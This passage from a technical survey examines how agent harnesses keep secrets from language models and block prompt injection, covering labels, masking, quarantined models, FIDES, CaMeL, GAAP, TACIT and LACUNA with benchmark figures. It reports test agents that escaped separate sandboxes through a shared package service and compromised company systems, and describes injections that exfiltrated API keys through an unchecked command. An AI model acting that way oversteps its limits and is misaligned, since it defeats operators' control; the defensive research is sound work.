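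GitHub's MCP server now has an option to label its results. It marks files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. A harness can then stop an agent from posting publicly once its conversation contains both private and untrusted content, as it did in the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated. But the labels are based on the repository, not on whether a file contains a secret, so a file with a token in it is labelled public if someone commits it to a public repository.

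GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has an experimental setting that keeps a label for the conversation and updates it after each tool result. So far, the setting enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's server and does not support servers from other providers. Microsoft describes no policy in this setting for shell commands, which the agent in the deployment example uses to run its script.

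Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has a security module that checks labels before each tool call. Depending on the settings, it blocks a violation or asks a person to review it. In an example from Microsoft, such a check prevents an accidental leak. An agent that handles Alex's email has read a message from Priya that contains unpublished sales figures. Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures, has written to ask about them. Only Alex may read text based on both messages, so the agent cannot reply to Marco on its own. It could do so if Priya had copied Marco on her message.

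Microsoft has published an open-source gateway that adds labels for servers that don't provide them. For each tool, a developer has to supply a description of the result's structure, a function that computes its labels and a policy. Microsoft has done this for selected tools in its own email and Teams servers.

An easier option is to infer labels from the short descriptions that many tools already provide. The harness can treat results from any tool that requires a login as private, and from any tool that reaches the open internet as untrusted. These labels are cautious but coarse. An agent that signs in to one service and searches the web once would have its conversation labeled both private and untrusted, so the rule against public posts would apply from then on.

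### What the labels depend on

None of these systems can correct a wrong label. In one AgentDojo test, a text written by the user contained what looked like planted instructions. RTBAS had labelled everything from the user as trusted, so it did not track them. A token in an old log file could also go untracked if nobody had marked it as secret.

RTBAS treats unlabelled data as public and trusted, so a forgotten label removes the protection without warning. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabelled data the most restrictive label instead, which is safer but makes label creep worse.

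Tools must also correctly label the data they return. Zhong and colleagues describe a messaging service in which one tool is allowed to send private data and another labels sent messages as public when it returns them. An agent could send the token to its own user, read the message back and receive the token without its secret label. Each call looks fine on its own because the mistake is in the second tool's labeling.

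Finally, the harness has to check every route by which data can leave, which security engineers call complete mediation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but mistakenly exempted one network-testing command. A researcher showed that planted instructions could make Claude Code use that command to send out API keys from a configuration file. Labeling the keys correctly would not have helped, because the harness did not check the command that sent them.

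The route can also pass through a service the agent legitimately needs. During internal tests at OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages. They used it to communicate with each other and reach the internet, and went on to compromise systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker was directing them. Labels kept by one agent's harness would not have followed data through that service unless the service also passed them on.

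## Withholding tool results from the model

Labels can stop an agent from sending a secret to the wrong people, but the model still reads the secret. To prevent that, the harness has to act on the tool result before it next queries the model. It can search the text for secrets and mask them, or it can store the result and show the model only a name for it.

### Masking secrets in the output

GitHub Actions, a service that runs build and deployment scripts, masks secrets in its logs of what each script prints. According to GitHub's *Secure use reference*, the masking relies largely on exact matches with stored secrets. GitHub also masks some text that was never stored as a secret but matches a format listed in its *Secrets reference*. These formats include GitHub access tokens, database connection strings and several kinds of Microsoft cloud keys.

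Agent harnesses can use both methods on tool results. Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, lets developers store a token as a "runtime secret". The deploy script reads the token from an environment variable as usual, but according to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, the harness replaces the value with a placeholder in tool results, the chat transcript and commits. OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, adds a secret to the environment when a command refers to it and masks the value in the command's output. The Warp terminal looks for typical formats instead. According to Warp's *Secret Redaction*, Warp checks terminal output against a list of patterns before sending it to its own servers or a model provider. The feature is off by default.

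According to OpenClaw's *Gateway logging*, OpenClaw doesn't mask tool results, even when the agent reads a file of environment variables. It masks secrets only when log entries reach a wider audience, for example in a support bundle. Many of those masks leave the first six and last four characters of longer values readable, so they hide only eight characters of an 18-character token.

### What matching misses

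GitHub does not promise that its masking will work. GitHub's *Secrets* explains that a secret can be transformed in multiple ways, and a transformed secret no longer matches the stored one.

Noninterference requires the masked output to be the same for any two tokens. This holds if the deploy script prints the token inside a fixed error message, because both outputs show the same placeholder. If the script prints a signature computed from the token, neither output contains a copy of the token to replace, so the two outputs still differ after masking.

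GitHub tells developers to register each derived value as a separate secret. That works for values they foresee. But a program can compute anything from its input, so no finite list covers everything it might print, and a filter that masked more text because it looked suspicious would also remove harmless output.

A simpler mismatch occurs when a developer stores a whole configuration file as one secret and the script prints only the password from it. GitHub's software also can't mask a secret that the current job doesn't use, such as an old token in a forgotten file. Format matching might catch that token, but a password that a person made up has no typical format. GitHub recommends running scripts with valid and invalid inputs and reading the logs, because it is hard to predict what a tool will print when it fails.

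Masking is still useful. The debug line in the deploy script prints the token unchanged, so a harness that knows the token can remove it. Careless print statements like this one caused many of the leaks that Chen and colleagues found in skills. OpenHands rightly claims only that its masking prevents accidental exposure.

Withholding tool results does not stop a command from sending a secret somewhere without printing it. Cursor's cloud agents run all terminal commands without asking and have internet access by default, and Cursor warns that prompt injection could exploit this to steal code. Cursor can also keep a secret out of the agent's environment, but only if the secret isn't needed after that environment is built.

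Masking can also damage the agent's work. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Cursor Cloud is redacting environment variable values found in code*, a user complained that the agent had become unusable. The reply explained that the model sees a placeholder wherever a file contains a masked value, and may write that placeholder back into the file. The user worked around the problem by keeping ordinary configuration out of the environment variables.

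### Showing the model a name

A harness can avoid searching for secrets by giving the model names instead of values. *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a wrapper program that lets the agent write a reference to a stored secret in a command. The wrapper looks up the value and passes it to the command, and a separate check blocks the agent's direct requests for the value. AWS calls this "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary". If the command prints the secret, the wrapper does not stop the output from returning to the agent.

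FIDES uses names for the results. Costa and colleagues call its two operations HIDE and EXPAND. When a tool returns a value $v$ with label $\ell$, and the conversation has label $\ell_\sigma$, HIDE works as follows:

- If $\ell \not\sqsubseteq \ell_\sigma$, so that reading $v$ would make the conversation's label more restrictive, the harness stores $v$ with its label under a new name and shows the model only the name.
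- Otherwise, if $v$ has parts, such as the fields of a record, the harness applies HIDE to each part.
- Otherwise the model sees $v$ itself.

Suppose the deploy tool returns a record with two fields. The developer has labelled the field `status` as public, while only the developer and the hosting company may read the field `log`, which contains the token. After a failed upload, the agent proceeds like this:

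1. The harness leaves `status` in place and stores the log under the name `#deploy_0.log`.
2. The model reads that the upload failed and that a log exists under that name. The conversation is still public.
3. The model requests an email to the hosting company's support team, with `#deploy_0.log` as the message.
4. EXPAND replaces the name with the stored log and its label. The harness checks the policy and sends the email, because the hosting company may read the log. It would block the same message to a public forum.

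The model could also simply retry the upload, which the labelled loop had to block, because here it has read only public text.

Hiding the log also protects values that masking would miss, such as a signature computed from the token. The name contains only the tool's name, a running number and the field's name, so the model sees the same name whatever the token is. The `status` field, however, may depend on whether the token is valid, and by labelling it public, the developer has decided to release that fact.

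The method needs tools that return separate, well-labelled fields. A shell tool's whole output gets the token's label, so the model would receive only a name in place of each result.

### What an agent can do without reading

Costa and colleagues divide tasks by whether the right actions depend on the data. Let $D$ be the set of possible starting data for a task $t$, and let $[\![t]\!]\,d$ be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data is $d$. The task is data-independent if

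$$\bigcap_{d \in D} ([\![t]\!]\, d)_{\mid \neg \text{Query}} \neq \varnothing,$$

where the subscript means that queries to the model don't count as actions. In other words, at least one sequence of tool calls, with one final response, works for all the data. Otherwise the task is data-dependent.

"Run the deploy script and email the log to the hosting company" is a data-independent task, because the same two calls work whatever the log contains. "Publish the site, and if that fails, fix the cause" is data-dependent, because the right fix depends on the error. An expired token needs to be replaced, while a misspelled folder name needs an edit to the script.

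An agent that sees only names cannot reliably complete a data-dependent task. Its model receives the same text whatever the data is, so it has no basis for choosing different calls. No single sequence of calls works for all possible data, so any sequence it chooses will fail in at least one case. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the limit comes from keeping the data secret.

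FIDES therefore has a tool called `inspect`, which puts a hidden value into the conversation. The conversation then takes on the value's label, so label creep returns. If the value contains the token, the model has now read it.

### A second model that reads for the first

Some tasks require a model to read the text, but it need not be the model that chooses the tool calls. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models to defend against prompt injection. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, an ordinary program between the two models, stores the text and gives the privileged model only names for it.

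If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch the email, store it under a name, and pass it to the quarantined model to summarize. The controller stores the summary under a second name. The privileged model then writes a reply containing the second name, and the controller replaces that name with the summary when it displays the reply. Instructions planted in the email therefore never reach the privileged model, which is the one that can act on them.

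Willison called his proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. The quarantined model could also write a summary that tricks the user into copying private data to an attacker's website.

He allowed one exception to the rule that the privileged model never reads the quarantined model's output. If the answer must be one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that it is and pass it on. Costa and colleagues extend this idea in a tool called `query_llm`. The planning model supplies a question, the names of the hidden values and a type for the answer, such as yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text. The software that runs the quarantined model enforces the type through constrained decoding, which excludes any continuation that would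 not fit at each step of the answer. A quarantined model that has to answer yes or no can't return the token, even if the log contains instructions to do so.

After the failed deployment, the planning model could query which of three causes the log describes: a rejected token, a network fault or a missing file. The harness stores the answer under a new name, with a label that records its type and who may read it. The planning model then reads the answer and, depending on the cause, requests a new token from the developer, retries the upload or looks for the file. A policy can permit further tool calls after the model has read a short answer but block them after it has read free text. Declassification rules address how much a short answer reveals about the secret.

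The type restricts only the form of the answer, so a planted line in the log could still make the quarantined model choose the wrong cause. The list also has to include the right cause. An agent usually needs the text of the error message to fix an unfamiliar error in its own code, and no short list made in advance can replace that text.

### Whose context counts

The quarantined model is also a language model, and it reads the whole log, including the token. Only the privileged model's context is therefore free of the token. This is not a flaw in Willison's design, which was meant to protect the privileged model from untrusted text, but it matters who runs the quarantined model when the log contains secrets.

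Costa and colleagues used the same model for both roles. If an outside company provides both models, that company receives the token even though the planning model does not.

| What reads the log | Planning model receives the token | Some model receives the token | Outside provider receives the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined model at an outside provider | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quarantined model on the user's own hardware | No | Yes | No |
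| Ordinary program | No | No | No |

Parsing a log with an ordinary program is safest when the log has a predictable format. A few lines of code can map the hosting service's error codes to the three causes without exposing the token to a model. The program will fail on messages its developer didn't anticipate, and a language model is most useful for those. If the harness uses an outside model, it can first mask known secrets in the log. Masking might miss a transformed copy, but it would catch the debug line.

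All three arrangements can keep the token from people who aren't authorized to see it. The quarantined model has no tools to send it anywhere, and a free-text answer inherits the log's label, so the harness can stop the answer from reaching the wrong recipient.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. They classified AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by what an agent must read. Their percentages work out to 26 tasks that an agent can complete with names alone, 51 that also need a quarantined model, and 20 that are data-dependent.

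With GPT-4o and no attack, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| Agent | Policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | Off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary loop with labels | On | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Names only | On | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | On | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

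Policy checks reduced task completion much less for FIDES than for the ordinary loop, except in travel, where many tools are allowed to run even after the model has read untrusted text. With the checks on, FIDES completed an average of 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary loop, and 16 points more with o1. Much of FIDES's remaining loss came from GPT-4o mixing up variable names and using the quarantined model inconsistently. With the checks off, FIDES completed 23.7 points fewer tasks than the ordinary loop with GPT-4o, and 6.3 points fewer with o1.

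Hiding text from the model also stopped most attacks without any policy checks. With GPT-4o and the checks off, 152 prompt injections succeeded against the ordinary loop, 21 against FIDES, and none against the agent that received only names. With the checks on, none succeeded against any of the three.

The completion rates include some lucky guesses. One task was to change the user's password if a transaction looked suspicious. The transaction descriptions were hidden, and the model changed the password because one amount was high, without reading any description. The benchmark counted this as a success. The names-only agent also got credit for tasks it should not have been able to do, partly by guessing and partly because some tasks required no action.

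These results are only indirect evidence about secrets. In the tests, FIDES hid data because it came from an untrusted source, not because it was confidential, and it did not use constrained decoding. An agent whose only secret is an access token in one log would probably lose less performance than these agents did, but an agent that could read none of its shell output would lose far more.

### Later measurements

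Largely the same team tested FIDES again with newer models. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, compared it with a new agent, Prudentia, which hides data in the same way but tells the planning model about the labels and policies. Prudentia's model has to write a plan before it reveals a hidden value. It can also ask the user to endorse the value, so that reading it does not restrict later actions. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed without any human approval:

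| Model | Ordinary loop with labels | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed about as many tasks without approvals as an ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals (72.3%). With approvals available, Prudentia needed about 7 approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with 41 for FIDES. So the loss in the 2025 results came largely from models that handled hidden values badly. GPT-4o was the exception and did worse with Prudentia's extra instructions than with FIDES.

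Kolluri and colleagues also ran Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments or upvote posts on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Both kinds of task are data-independent. Prudentia needed no approvals and resisted every attack, while planted instructions diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. With every model, Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, because the model didn't see the planted text.

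With GPT-4o, the extra steps made an AgentDojo task cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much with FIDES as with the ordinary labelled loop, and about 4 to 10 times as much with Prudentia. Prudentia's average cost was still at most 6.3 US cents per task, and Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce it.

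## Checked plans and typed programs

In FIDES, the planning model chooses each tool call itself, so its choices cannot depend on a value it has not read. If the model instead writes a program, the program can branch on that value. For example, the program could upload the site, check whether the log describes a network fault, and retry the upload only if it does. The software that runs the program reads the log and picks the branch, and the log never enters the model's context.

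In several systems, the model writes a program that refers to hidden values by name, and a trusted interpreter or compiler controls where the values can go. Such a program can complete some data-dependent tasks without revealing the data, if the model anticipated the right cases.

### CaMeL's fixed plan

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) applied the idea to prompt injection. A model that sees only trusted input writes the whole plan in a restricted form of Python, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. The plan can call a quarantined model to extract values, such as an email address, from text that tools return. CaMeL's interpreter runs the plan and records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a short policy function. The policy for changing a password, for example, denies the call unless the new password came from the user.

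Planted text can change a value but cannot add a step, because the plan is complete before any model reads the text. For the same reason, the agent cannot revise its plan after an unexpected result. *Kaer* (2026), a study of replanning in teams of agents, points out that a plan written in advance succeeds only if it already contains the steps needed to handle any obstacle that arises. Anticipating obstacles makes plans long. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while plans for operating a desktop computer averaged 41.1 and 39.7 in one version of the system.

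A harness can check a complete plan before running anything. Nikolaou and colleagues translate CaMeL's plans into a state machine and look for rule violations with a model checker, a program that examines every possible path. They could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies on tool calls this way. But they leave confidentiality to CaMeL's runtime checks, because the harness often learns who may read a file only when a tool returns it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python makes advance checks difficult, and recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

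### GAAP's labels and permissions

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), a system designed for personal assistants that send emails, book travel and order goods. GAAP has its own planning language and lets the model write a new plan after seeing some results.

GAAP assumes an adversary who sees everything the model reads, controls everything it writes, and may run some of the services the agent uses. Even then, GAAP is meant to disclose the user's data only to parties the user has approved. Costa and colleagues assumed that adversaries could not observe queries to the model. GAAP instead counts the model's provider among the parties that need approval, so it requires the user's permission before putting a private value into the model's context. A developer could therefore store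 the deployment token in GAAP, let an upload tool use it, and refuse to show it to any model.

The private data store keeps each value under a name, such as "date of birth". The model receives the list of names but not the values. When a plan requests a value, the interpreter attaches the name as a label, so the model cannot mislabel it. If an attacker persuades the model to use the user's Social Security number wherever a phone number is needed, the value is still labeled as a Social Security number, and GAAP checks the permission for that label. Because the model sees the names, the user can reject a proposed name that would reveal private information. Data from outside the store is labeled with its source, such as a file path.

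A GAAP plan contains only tool calls and comparisons that select the next instruction. The output of a tool call normally inherits the labels of its inputs. When a plan branches on a private value, GAAP adds that value's label to every instruction on both branches until they rejoin. Labelling the branch that does not run closes the gap that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. If the user has not permitted a call, the plan continues with an error value that also carries the labels, so a later step cannot freely reveal that GAAP blocked the call.

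Before each call, GAAP looks up every pair of data item and recipient in its permission database. If the database doesn't cover a pair, GAAP prompts the user. It saves the reply for next time unless the user chose to allow the disclosure just once.

GAAP also needs a short description, called an annotation, of what each tool does with its inputs. The annotation states who receives the data and which inputs may reappear in the result. For sending email, it lists the addressee as the recipient, so GAAP can ask whether `feedback.txt` may go to a particular address. Without annotations, GAAP would have to ask whether everything in the file system may go to everyone the email server can reach.

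Under the annotation for a restaurant's ordering tool, the reply may include the ordered items but not the password, so GAAP doesn't put the password's label on the reply. But the reply can indicate success or failure, which may depend on whether the password was correct. Whoever wrote the annotation decided, in effect, that the password's correctness could be public.

A wrong annotation can do more damage. Suppose the hosting service is annotated as never returning the token, but it returns an error page that quotes the whole request. The result then contains the token without its label. GAAP might ask the user to approve sharing an "upload result" with the model without mentioning the token, or it might not ask at all. If a tool has no annotation, GAAP treats the result as possibly containing everything the service has received, which is safer but leads to more approval requests.

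Finally, the disclosure log records which data each outside party or file has received through GAAP. GAAP can therefore restore the token's label when the agent rereads a note from an earlier session, which addresses the gap Cai and colleagues criticised. The log doesn't record anything the user uploads without GAAP, but GAAP can still label a later download by its source.

### One plan with a step back to the model

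In one of Stanley and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to email a file to Alice and, if the email goes through, to do the task the file describes. The model writes a seven-instruction plan. The labels and checks in the table follow from GAAP's rules and the published annotations.

| Step | Instruction | What GAAP does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the file | Labels the text with the file's path |
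| 2 | Get Alice's address from the private data store | Labels the address with its name |
| 3 | Email the file to the address | Checks that Alice may receive the labelled data |
| 4 | Ask a quarantined model whether the email tool reported success | Checks that this model may receive the tool's reply, which carries the file's label |
| 5 | Go to step 6 if the answer is yes, otherwise to step 7 | Adds the file's label to both branches |
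| 6 | Give the file's text to the planning model and request a new plan | Checks that the planning model may receive the file |
| 7 | Tell the user that the email failed | Shows the message to the user |

The model reads nothing from the file before step 6. If the user allows that step, the model reads the text and writes a second plan. Every call in the new plan carries the file's label. If the file contains a request to order coffee, GAAP has to check that the restaurant may receive information from the file, even if the order mentions only coffee.

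Label creep therefore returns, but only for data that the plan passes back to the model. The file might also contain planted instructions that the new plan might follow, but the plan still could not disclose private data to anyone without permission.

### Attacks, task success and cost

Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP with GPT-5.6-Sol on 20 tasks that used 48 tools. They combined each task with seven attacks, which planted instructions in files, discount listings or earlier messages. One attack tried to reveal a medical diagnosis through the agent's choice of tool. None of the seven attacks succeeded against GAAP. All seven succeeded on at least one task against an undefended agent. Five did so against an agent with a second model judging each tool call, and five did so against Conseca, in which an isolated model writes a policy for the task.

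Many combinations gave the attacker no real opportunity, such as those that paired a discount attack with a task involving no purchase. The researchers estimate that an attack could apply in 64 of the 140 combinations. The case for a guarantee therefore depends more on GAAP's design than on these tests, but Stanley and colleagues do not give a formal proof like the one Garby and colleagues produced for LLMbda.

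GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the undefended agent, a difference of 10 percentage points. On AgentDojo the two performed about equally. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often take unexpected turns, GAAP did 10% worse. The AgentDyn paper had reported that CaMeL completed none of those tasks. For both benchmarks, Stanley and colleagues assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so these results show how planning affects task completion but not how refused permissions would. They did enforce permissions on their own 20 tasks, and no task failed because of a refusal.

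Some of the failures came from instructions that the model wrote too early. In a shopping task, the plan included an instruction never to repeat the checkout, whatever the shop replied. The shop then asked for a one-time code and another attempt, but the agent never retried.

To measure the burden on users, Stanley and colleagues ran 100 tasks. GAAP made an average of 1.5 requests to the user per task with stored permissions and 3.8 without them. Of the 1.5 requests, 0.8 concerned tool calls and the rest concerned sharing data with a model. Stored permissions may save fewer requests in practice, because 80 of the tasks were variations on the other 20 and could reuse many answers. Conseca made only 0.2 requests per task because it often classified a disclosure as safe without consulting the user.

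GAAP was also slower and more expensive. The 157 tasks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn cost $80.78 to run, compared with $28.25 for the undefended agent. The average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. Much of the extra cost came from branches that the model wrote but the agent never used.

### What GAAP leaves out

GAAP treats the user's prompt as public. If a developer pastes the token into it, the provider receives the token before GAAP can protect it. Stanley and colleagues suggest that another program could remove private data from prompts first, but users would then have to trust that program. An adversary can also learn when the user sends prompts and in what order.

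GAAP protects confidentiality but not integrity. A prompt injection could still make the agent replace the website with a blank page, as long as this disclosed no private data.

Stanley and colleagues also leave out coding agents that use a shell. These agents write scripts as they work, which makes their contact with outside services harder to analyse than calls to tools with defined inputs. GAAP could protect the deployment token if the developer provided an upload tool that takes the token as a separate input, but it could not follow the token through the existing deploy script.

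### Rejecting a leak before the program runs

GAAP's interpreter checks disclosures while a plan runs. TACIT, the system presented in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses a compiler to check a program before it runs and reject it if it would leak data. The agent must write its actions in Scala 3, a general-purpose programming language.

TACIT relies on capabilities, which are values that a program must hold to do things such as write a file or use the network. An experimental Scala feature called capture checking records in a value's type which capabilities the value can reach. A value of type $A^{\{x,y\}}$ has the ordinary type $A$ and may use the capabilities $x$ and $y$. A plain $A$ may use none. The types are ordered as

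$$A <: A^{\{x\}} <: A^{\{x,y\}},$$

where $<:$ means that a value of the type on the left is acceptable wherever the program expects the type on the right. The reverse doesn't hold, so a function that can use the network cannot stand in for one that must not.

The harness puts secrets in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's program can process the contents through the wrapper's `map` method, but `map` accepts only functions that use no capabilities. Suppose the hosting token is in a file that the developer has marked as classified:

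```scala
val token = readClassified("secrets/hosting-token.txt")
val clean = token.map(t => t.trim)             // accepted
val leak  = token.map(t => { println(t); t })  // rejected
```

The second line removes stray spaces from the token and needs no capability. The function in the third line prints, which requires a capability for output, so its type is `String ->{io} String`, where `io` stands for that capability. But `map` accepts only functions whose type has nothing in the braces, so the compiler reports a type error and none of the program runs. The agent reads the error and can try again.

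The result of `map` is also `Classified`, so a signature computed from the token, or even the token's length, stays wrapped. When the agent prints a wrapped value outside `map`, the model receives `Classified(****)` and the user sees the real value in a separate terminal. The model's context is the same whatever the token is, which masking could not ensure for signatures and lengths.

Error messages can also leak secrets. In one version of TACIT, if a function fails while processing a classified value, the system hides the whole error message from the model. This prevents the leak, but it also makes the program appear to have worked.

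The compiler can check confidentiality in advance because it enforces a simpler rule than CaMeL does. Code inside `map` may not have any outside effect, so the compiler doesn't need to consider who is allowed to read the file. The rule also prevents some legitimate uses of a secret. For example, TACIT's published functions for web requests take ordinary text, so the agent cannot pass them a wrapped token. The developer would have to add a trusted upload function that accepts the wrapped token and sends it only to the hosting service.

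Some tasks, such as summarising a classified report, require a language model to read the secret. TACIT sends these to a separate model that the user trusts, normally one on the user's own hardware, and wraps the answer. The cloud model that writes the programs never receives the report or the summary.

### The experiment with and without the wrapper

Odersky and colleagues tested two cloud models on a software project that contained API keys, a database and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials per model. In another 11 trials, the user asked for secrets directly or under a false pretext. Each model did every trial both with and without the `Classified` wrapper. The table shows how often the agent's output contained no secret:

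| Model | Trials | With wrapper | Without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 requests for secrets | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 requests for secrets | 100% | 27.3% |

Most of the benefit came in the 11 trials where the user asked for secrets. Without the wrapper, the injections succeeded only three times, all with MiniMax. The test probably understates how much the wrapper protects the model's context, because it checked the agent's output. Without the wrapper, a model could read an API key, decline to repeat it, and still pass the test, even though the provider had received the key.

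The wrapper did not make the agents less useful. Claude completed 99.2% of the 120 ordinary trials with it and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Odersky and colleagues caution that Claude's improvement may be an artefact, because without the wrapper Claude often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

Writing Scala also did little harm to the models' performance. In simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

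The guarantee does not cover leaks through timing or termination. It also does not cover external programs that the agent starts, because the Scala compiler cannot check what they do. If the agent ran the deploy script as an external program, the compiler's check would not cover the script's output. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox.

### Code written after the secret is available

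With TACIT, the cloud model must write the function for `map` before anyone has looked at the secret, so the function cannot adapt to an unexpected format. *LACUNA*, by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), whose team largely overlaps with TACIT's, addresses this problem. A LACUNA program can contain a placeholder that specifies a task and the type of result it needs. When the program reaches the placeholder, a model writes the missing code, and the compiler checks that code before any of it runs.

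A placeholder can also be inside `map`, where a trusted local model reads the classified value and writes code to process it. The code still cannot use any capability, so it can adapt to the secret but cannot send it anywhere. The cloud model receives only the surrounding program. GAAP's second plan also lets a model respond to data, but LACUNA can do this without showing the data to the cloud model.

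Zhao and colleagues compared LACUNA with TACIT and CaMeL on AgentDojo, using the published figures for the other two. The table shows the share of tasks each system completed, and how many of about 950 prompt injections succeeded per model:

| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
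| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

No system was best in every case. CaMeL did much better than the others on workspace and Slack tasks with o4-mini-high, but failed almost all the travel tasks with Gemini. The successful attack on TACIT was arguably a scoring error, because the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker had recommended a different hotel.

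Zhao and colleagues connect LACUNA's failures to a limit of the approach. The compiler prevents a program from using capabilities it doesn't have, but an injection can still lead the model to misuse those the program does have. A program that needs to send email, for example, could send an unwanted message without causing a type error.

LACUNA also depends heavily on how well the model writes Scala. In another customer service test with DeepSeek V4 Flash, it completed 76.0% of tasks, 14 percentage points below the 90.0% completed with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call these results "on par". With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the compiler rejected 89% of the programs for one group of tasks. Rejected programs never run, so bad code makes the agent less useful without making it less secure.

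### What each system has to trust

All four systems limit what an untrusted program can do with a secret, but they rely on different components to work correctly.

| System | What checks the program | What else must be right | Which models may read the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | An interpreter for restricted Python, at each tool call | Labels, policies and the user's request | A quarantined model |
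| GAAP | An interpreter for a small planning language, at each tool call | Tool annotations and the user's permissions | Only models that the user permits |
| TACIT | The Scala compiler, before the program runs | Library code and the list of classified files | A trusted local model |
| LACUNA | The Scala compiler, before each generated piece runs | Library code and the capabilities available to that piece | A trusted local model |

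GAAP's planning language is simple partly so that its interpreter can be simple. Stanley and colleagues also built a version that used ordinary Python, but existing tools could not track every flow of data in Python. The Scala compiler is much larger than GAAP's interpreter, although it has many other users who may find its faults. Researchers have produced computer-checked proofs for the type system behind capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues say a further proof would be needed to show that TACIT's safe mode, a restricted version of Scala, delivers the promised protection.

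Safe mode forbids features that could make the compiler lose track of a capability, such as unchecked type conversions. Some library code needs those features, for example to cache results. Its programmer can mark such code as safe, and the compiler then accepts it without the usual checks. The programmer is then responsible for making sure that it is safe.

TACIT's trusted upload function could fail in the same way as a wrong annotation in GAAP. Suppose it returns the hosting service's reply as ordinary text. If the service sends back an error page containing the token, the compiler won't catch the leak, because the function's type marks the reply as public. The function could wrap the whole reply instead, but that would also hide from the model whether the upload had worked. Returning only "worked" or "failed" would give the model the outcome without exposing the token.

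A correct description can also become wrong when a tool changes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a tool that begins forwarding data to another service while its name and inputs stay the same. A harness still using the old description would miss the new recipient. The paper suggests giving each tool an explicit contract that lists the data it may send, who may receive it and what it may change. The harness would compare the contract with the user's policy before each call, and would have to reconsider existing permissions whenever the tool's behavior changed.

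## Tracking information inside the shell

A contract can describe a tool that does the same kind of thing on every call, but a shell command can do almost anything. The deploying agent requests only the name of the deploy script. That script may start build, compression and upload programs, which pass data to each other through pipes, temporary files and the network. One of them opens the file that contains the token. None of this appears in the command, and the model sees only what the programs print. This is largely why GAAP excludes agents that use a shell.

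Two identical commands can have different effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uploads a status report to GitHub, copies a confidential list of servers into the report, and then runs the same upload command again. The second upload leaks the list, but a monitor can't distinguish it from the harmless first one unless it tracks where the report's contents came from.

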